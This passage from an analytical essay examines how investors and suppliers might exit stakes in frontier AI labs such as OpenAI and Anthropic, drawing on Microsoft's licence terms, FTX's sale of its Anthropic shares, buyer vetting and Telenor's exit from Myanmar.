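Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows that an exit can have many parts. The two companies revised their agreement in October 2025. According to OpenAI, Microsoft kept its rights to model weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models, none of which fell under a category called "research IP". Microsoft also became free to pursue artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most work, alone or with other partners.

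A further amendment in 2026 made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products, which runs through 2032, non-exclusive. It also let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud company. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. In late July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the companies had revised the partnership "again", but it described the end of exclusivity, so this may be the same amendment.

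Microsoft therefore has at least four ties to OpenAI: it owns shares, holds a licence to OpenAI's models, supplies computing power and receives a cut of revenue. Selling the shares would end only the first. The buyer would get no right to the weights, because the licence belongs to Microsoft and a company usually can't transfer such a licence without the licensor's consent. That protects against a worse owner getting the weights, but it also means Microsoft could announce a principled exit and go on using OpenAI's models for years.

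Giving up the revenue share would leave OpenAI with more money. Similarly, when TotalEnergies gave up its Yadana shares without payment, its partners gained. A company that wanted neither to profit from OpenAI nor to enrich it could keep collecting the payments and give them away.

Microsoft also lost some leverage when its exclusivity ended. While it had exclusive rights, it could have made a serious threat to withdraw or restrict OpenAI's products. OpenAI can now take its business to a competitor of Microsoft's, though it would need one with enough spare capacity.

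### Selling a whole lab

The closest match to Telenor's exit is a parent company selling an entire lab. Elon Musk's xAI, which runs the chatbot Grok, is part of the rocket company SpaceX, according to ArcaMax. If SpaceX sold xAI, the buyer would get the weights, the research and users' stored conversations along with the company, just as M1 Group got Telenor's call records by buying the company that held them.

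Chatbot conversations can reveal more than call records because they contain what people typed, which may include illnesses, political opinions and plans they have told nobody else about. A government looking for its opponents could search an archive of these conversations by topic.

The owner could also close the lab and delete every copy of the weights. That would keep the models from a successor more completely than a phone company could withhold its masts. The researchers would still take their knowledge to other labs, and the computers would go to other customers.

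### Which labs have listed shares

Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. Its listing was the largest ever, overtaking SpaceX's earlier that year (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). Investors can also buy into xAI through SpaceX, so it joins Google's and Meta's AI work, which has long been open to investors through the parent companies. In May, OpenAI was preparing a confidential application to list, according to a Reuters report relayed by Euronext, the European exchange operator.

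A seller on an exchange cannot choose the buyer. Anthropic (2026) announced that some of its existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares as part of the listing. At $83 a share, they received a little under $2 billion before fees, and banks distributed the shares among investors the sellers did not know.

Most of those buyers are unlikely to have bad intentions. ABC News' *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected up to 20% of the shares on offer to go to ordinary savers. If the company joins the Nasdaq 100 index, funds that copy the index, including one with about $457 billion invested, will buy its shares automatically. These funds buy shares regardless of whether a lab tests its models properly, but they have no plan to make it test them less.

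Owners of very large stakes can still either sell a whole block privately to a buyer they choose, or sell gradually to thousands of anonymous buyers so that nobody gains much influence. For someone worried about a worse owner, the gradual sale will often be safer.

### The sale of FTX's stake in Anthropic

The best-documented change of ownership at a frontier lab was a forced sale rather than an exit on principle. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought shares in Anthropic for $500 million, and by early 2024 its stake of about 8% was worth more than $1 billion, according to the crypto news site The Block. FTX had gone bankrupt by then, and the people winding it up had to sell the shares to repay its customers.

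They arranged to sell most of the stake for $884 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* lists the main buyers named in the court papers. ATIC Third International Investment Company took 16 million shares, more than half of those on sale, for nearly $500 million. ATIC has ties to Mubadala, an investment fund linked to the government of Abu Dhabi. The trading firm Jane Street spent nearly $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity over $44 million.

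Saudi investors were not allowed to take part in the sale, but reports differ on who excluded them. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* says Anthropic blocked them on national security grounds, while The Block says FTX ruled them out. The two accounts, which cite the same CNBC report, could both be partly true if FTX was running the sale and accepted an objection from Anthropic.

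It matters who rejected the buyer, because a bankrupt company's representatives must raise money for its creditors and have little freedom to turn down a high bidder on principle. If Anthropic objected, the company that stayed behind protected itself against a buyer it distrusted. By contrast, Myanmar's junta, which also stayed behind, rejected a foreign owner in favour of a local one with army ties.

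The largest buyer had links to Abu Dhabi's government, so the sale didn't exclude Gulf governments in general. Whoever excluded Saudi Arabia evidently considered it a greater risk than Abu Dhabi, but the reports don't explain why. Both are monarchies without free national elections, so a seller who objected to all authoritarian owners would probably have excluded both.

A passive stake would not have given ATIC the weights or any control over research. It could still have given Abu Dhabi some influence, even without votes, because a lab that hopes to raise more money from a rich shareholder has a reason to avoid offending it. This influence grows with the amount the lab still has to raise.

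### Agreeing on the exit before investing

Telenor had no exit plan before the coup. An investor in an AI lab can do much better by negotiating exit terms just before it pays, when it has the most bargaining power.

A backer could ask that its board or observer seat end when it sells its shares, so that no buyer inherits the seat. It could also give the lab the first chance to buy the shares, or pay in instalments. Google and Amazon already pay Anthropic in instalments, and Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, Rijo found. Another backer could make later payments depend on safety conditions, such as outside testing before each release. If the lab broke the conditions, the backer would stop paying and would have no extra shares to sell, so it would have no buyer to vet for them.

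A popular lab may refuse such terms, or accept them and replace the missing instalment with someone else's money. The terms should work best when the lab is short of funds or when several large investors ask for them.

Contracts that restrict resale are more useful when leaving an American AI lab than they would have been in Myanmar. Telenor asked M1 for no human rights terms, and would have struggled to enforce any there, but an investor in an American lab could sue in an American court. The contract also has to require the first buyer to impose the same terms on the next buyer. Once shares trade on an exchange, nobody can impose conditions on the people who buy them.

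### Finding out who will really own the stake

How carefully a seller should check a buyer depends on what the buyer will be able to do. Investigating someone who wants 0.1% of a lab, with no voting rights or access to information, would waste money. Selling the whole lab calls for at least the inquiry that the Norwegian NCP wanted from Telenor, including an assessment of the danger to users as well as a sanctions check.

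Between these extremes, the seller has to find out who funds and controls the buyer named in the contract. Investors often pool their money in a company set up for a single purchase, much as M1 bought Telenor Myanmar through a new company in Singapore. The seller of a large stake should ask who has invested in such a company, who has lent to it and who can give it instructions.

The seller should ask again who owns the buyer just before the sale closes, because the owner may have changed since the signing, as in Telenor's sale. A private seller can add a contract term that lets it withdraw if the buyer's ownership changes before closing. The FTX sales needed a court's approval, which had a similar effect because the buyers' names became public before the deals were final.

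Later changes are harder to deal with, because a seller who has left can't act on them unless the contract still gives it some power, such as the right to approve a resale for the first three years.

### Leaving less behind

The lesson about reducing the asset applies most strongly to suppliers and controlling owners. A cloud company that leaves can delete the weights it hosts and give up its licence. The lab keeps its own copy, so the models stay just as capable, but there is one fewer place from which someone could steal or misuse them.

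A controlling owner can limit what a buyer learns about users by regularly deleting old conversations, starting years before any sale. Telenor might have done the same with its call logs. The owner could also keep its most dangerous model out of the sale, though a buyer would then pay less. The buyer might also reasonably wonder whether the seller had kept copies of the other models.

A minority investor can remove much less before it leaves. An investor in Anthropic can't remove the votes from its Class A shares, because they don't convert into any other class. It can only make sure that nobody gets all of its shares at once.

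### Coming back and speaking out

The lesson from Russia about buy-back options, that a seller shouldn't rely on returning, also applies to a listed lab. Anyone can buy its shares, but the price may have risen too far for a former investor to rebuild its stake. FTX paid $500 million for a stake that was about 8% of Anthropic in early 2024. When Anthropic listed at a value of $1.5 trillion, 8% would have cost $120 billion. An investor who sold in protest and returned after the lab reformed could probably afford only a tiny stake, and would not get its old board seat back.

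With a warning, Telenor's customers could have taken precautions, but a reckless lab may endanger nearly everyone, and most people can do little with a warning. Regulators, outside researchers and other investors can do more. A departing backer usually has a duty of confidentiality, but it can say publicly that it is leaving over safety without revealing the lab's secrets. If it sells quietly, the lab's managers may not learn that safety was the reason.

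### An investor with 5% and an observer seat

Suppose an investor owns 5% of a private lab worth $200 billion, a stake worth $10 billion. The investor has a board observer, who can attend meetings and read the board papers but not vote. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, as at Anthropic, so the investor's shares carry about 2.5% of the votes. In March the observer learns that the lab plans to cut the safety testing of its next model from ten weeks to three.

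The investor's votes are useless here, but its board observer can still ask who approved the change, request an outside evaluation and tell other investors on the board that the matter is serious. Suppose this has a one in ten chance of restoring the ten weeks. The investor loses little by trying, since it can still sell in the summer. It should write down in March what would make it leave, so that it doesn't accept a cut to five weeks in April and then another to four in May.

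If the lab goes ahead with three weeks, the investor has learned that its seat gives it little influence over the question it cares about most. It then looks for a buyer and gets three offers.

| Buyer | Price | What happens to the seat |
|---|---|---|
| An investment fund that wants faster releases | $10 billion | The fund wants to take it over |
| Six pension funds | $9.6 billion | It ends |
| The lab itself | $9 billion | It ends |

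Of the three, only the investment fund is likely to be a worse owner, mainly because of the observer seat. An observer who praised every shortcut could make it easier for the managers to take more. Selling to the pension funds avoids this but brings in $400 million less.

The investor could have saved this large sum if its original agreement had said that the seat ends with a sale. The investment fund would then have got only 2.5% of the votes in a company whose founders control the majority. The investor could have taken the higher price with a fairly clear conscience, or the fund might have lost interest.

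Selling to the lab has the advantage of taking out $9 billion that might otherwise pay for a great deal of computing power. It also brings in no new owner. Each remaining shareholder owns slightly more, so a 10% stake becomes about 10.5%. The army's conglomerate gained control when Myanmar Brewery bought out Kirin, but here the founders already have control. The objection is that, with $9 billion less, the lab may cut its safety work first.

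On these figures, the pension funds look like the best buyers. Selling to them doesn't affect the lab's finances, nobody hostile takes the seat, and the investor loses only 4% of the price.

The investor would be in a worse position if the lab had listed before March. American law forbids trading a listed company's shares on important information that the public doesn't have. If the news about the testing would move the share price, the investor would have to wait until it came out to sell. The backers who know most about a lab's failings may therefore be unable to sell when they want to, which is another reason to settle the exit early.

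### Where the comparison with Myanmar and Russia fails

In Myanmar, the sale changed who ran the network. When an investor sells 5% of a lab, the same people keep running it with the same models, so the sale can make only a small difference to the harm. The main danger is what the lab would have done anyway, and someone who worries a great deal about who buys a small stake may be giving that danger too little attention.

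No army threatens the seller's staff either, so the seller cannot use Telenor's best defence. A company that leaves an AI lab can take several months, ask outsiders for advice, delete what it should delete and publish its reasons. It may lose money or face a lawsuit, but those risks are a much weaker excuse for a careless exit than a threat to staff.

In some respects, though, the AI case is harder. Telenor could identify the likely victims and how the records would hurt them. The danger from future AI models is more speculative and possibly far greater, so two honest sellers could estimate the expected harm very differently. Somebody who obtained a lab's weights could also copy them and use them anywhere, whereas a phone network stays in one country.

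### How far governments could choose the buyer

The governments of Myanmar and Russia controlled exits by refusing to approve sales. Democratic governments have similar powers, but have so far used them more to block buyers than to choose who buys. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment, a group of federal agencies, can review foreign purchases of American companies, and the president can block them. For companies with sensitive technology, the committee can review even a small stake if the foreign buyer gets a board or observer seat, or access to unpublished technical information.

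The offers in the example differ in the same way. A foreign fund that wanted the observer seat could face a review, while one that bought the same shares as a purely passive investment probably would not. But the review is meant to protect national security and covers only foreign buyers, so an American billionaire who wanted to abolish a lab's safety team would not have to pass it.

Competition authorities can examine domestic buyers too. Lina Khan opened an inquiry into the cloud companies' AI deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission. Lichtenberg reported that she told Axios the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about. But if a regulator forced Amazon or Google to sell its stake to reduce the power of big technology companies, the Class N shares would generally turn into voting shares. The buyer could then have more formal power over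 Anthropic than the seller had.

For the sale of a whole lab, a government might go further and approve only a buyer it liked. That could keep weights away from a hostile state, but it could also let officials favour a buyer who would help them with surveillance, which is close to what happened in Myanmar. At Anthropic, the co-founders' votes could decide a proposed sale, as ABC News notes, so a government could not impose a buyer through its approval powers alone. It would also need the co-founders' agreement or a law that let it force a sale.

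### Should careful backers leave?

The best-known recent call to leave addressed employees. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter (Bengio (2026), in *Bengio*) to the researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He told those who truly put safety first that it was time to leave the frontier companies.

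Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He says each American company believes it must win because only it would use the technology morally. He rejects this belief, which is the replacement argument applied to whole labs. He admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He says he isn't judging those who stay, but asks them to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of the effort.

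He grants that staff have reasons to stay, mainly because they have much more information and resources than the public. A researcher who stays may find a fault that no outsider could. If careful people leave, less careful ones may replace them.

Leaving Anthropic can also affect votes. The company is creating a special class of shares that lets employees vote on certain limited matters, and they lose these shares if they join a competitor. According to Mowshowitz, employees can help the co-founders overrule the trust. If many safety-minded staff left for competitors, the remaining employees would have more of a say in whether the trust was overruled.

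Some employees have left for jobs where they can still put pressure on the labs. Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. If he is right, it matters less who owns any one lab, because careful and careless owners face much the same pressure. A careful investor's exit would then make little difference, good or bad.

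Bengio's argument doesn't easily apply to investors. A researcher who resigns takes away skills that the lab needs and can use them elsewhere, but an investor who sells existing shares takes nothing from the lab, because the money comes from the buyer. Refusing to provide new money is closer to resigning, but it would hardly slow a lab as rich as Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its October filing, the company had $131 billion on hand, and it then raised nearly $118 billion more through its listing and a sale of shares to its suppliers.

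The idea of moving resources to people who work on the problem from outside does apply to leaving an AI lab. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that is safe by design, and reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. The hypothetical investor could give LawZero the same amount, about 2% of the $9.6 billion it got from the pension funds, and this would probably achieve more than the sale itself.

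The case for staying is strongest for backers who can name something they can change. An investor with a board seat may be able to, and a supplier of scarce chips certainly can, provided it makes demands while it still has something to withhold. A shareholder with no votes and no inside information has almost no influence to lose. It can sell if it doesn't want to profit from the lab, but it shouldn't expect the lab to change its behavior as a result.

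Investors also have at least as much reason as researchers to distrust their own arguments for staying. When Anthropic listed, Amazon and Google had a combined paper profit of roughly $260 billion on their stakes. If either company argued that it was keeping its shares so a worse owner wouldn't get them, people would be right to ask how it had used those shares differently from how another owner would have.
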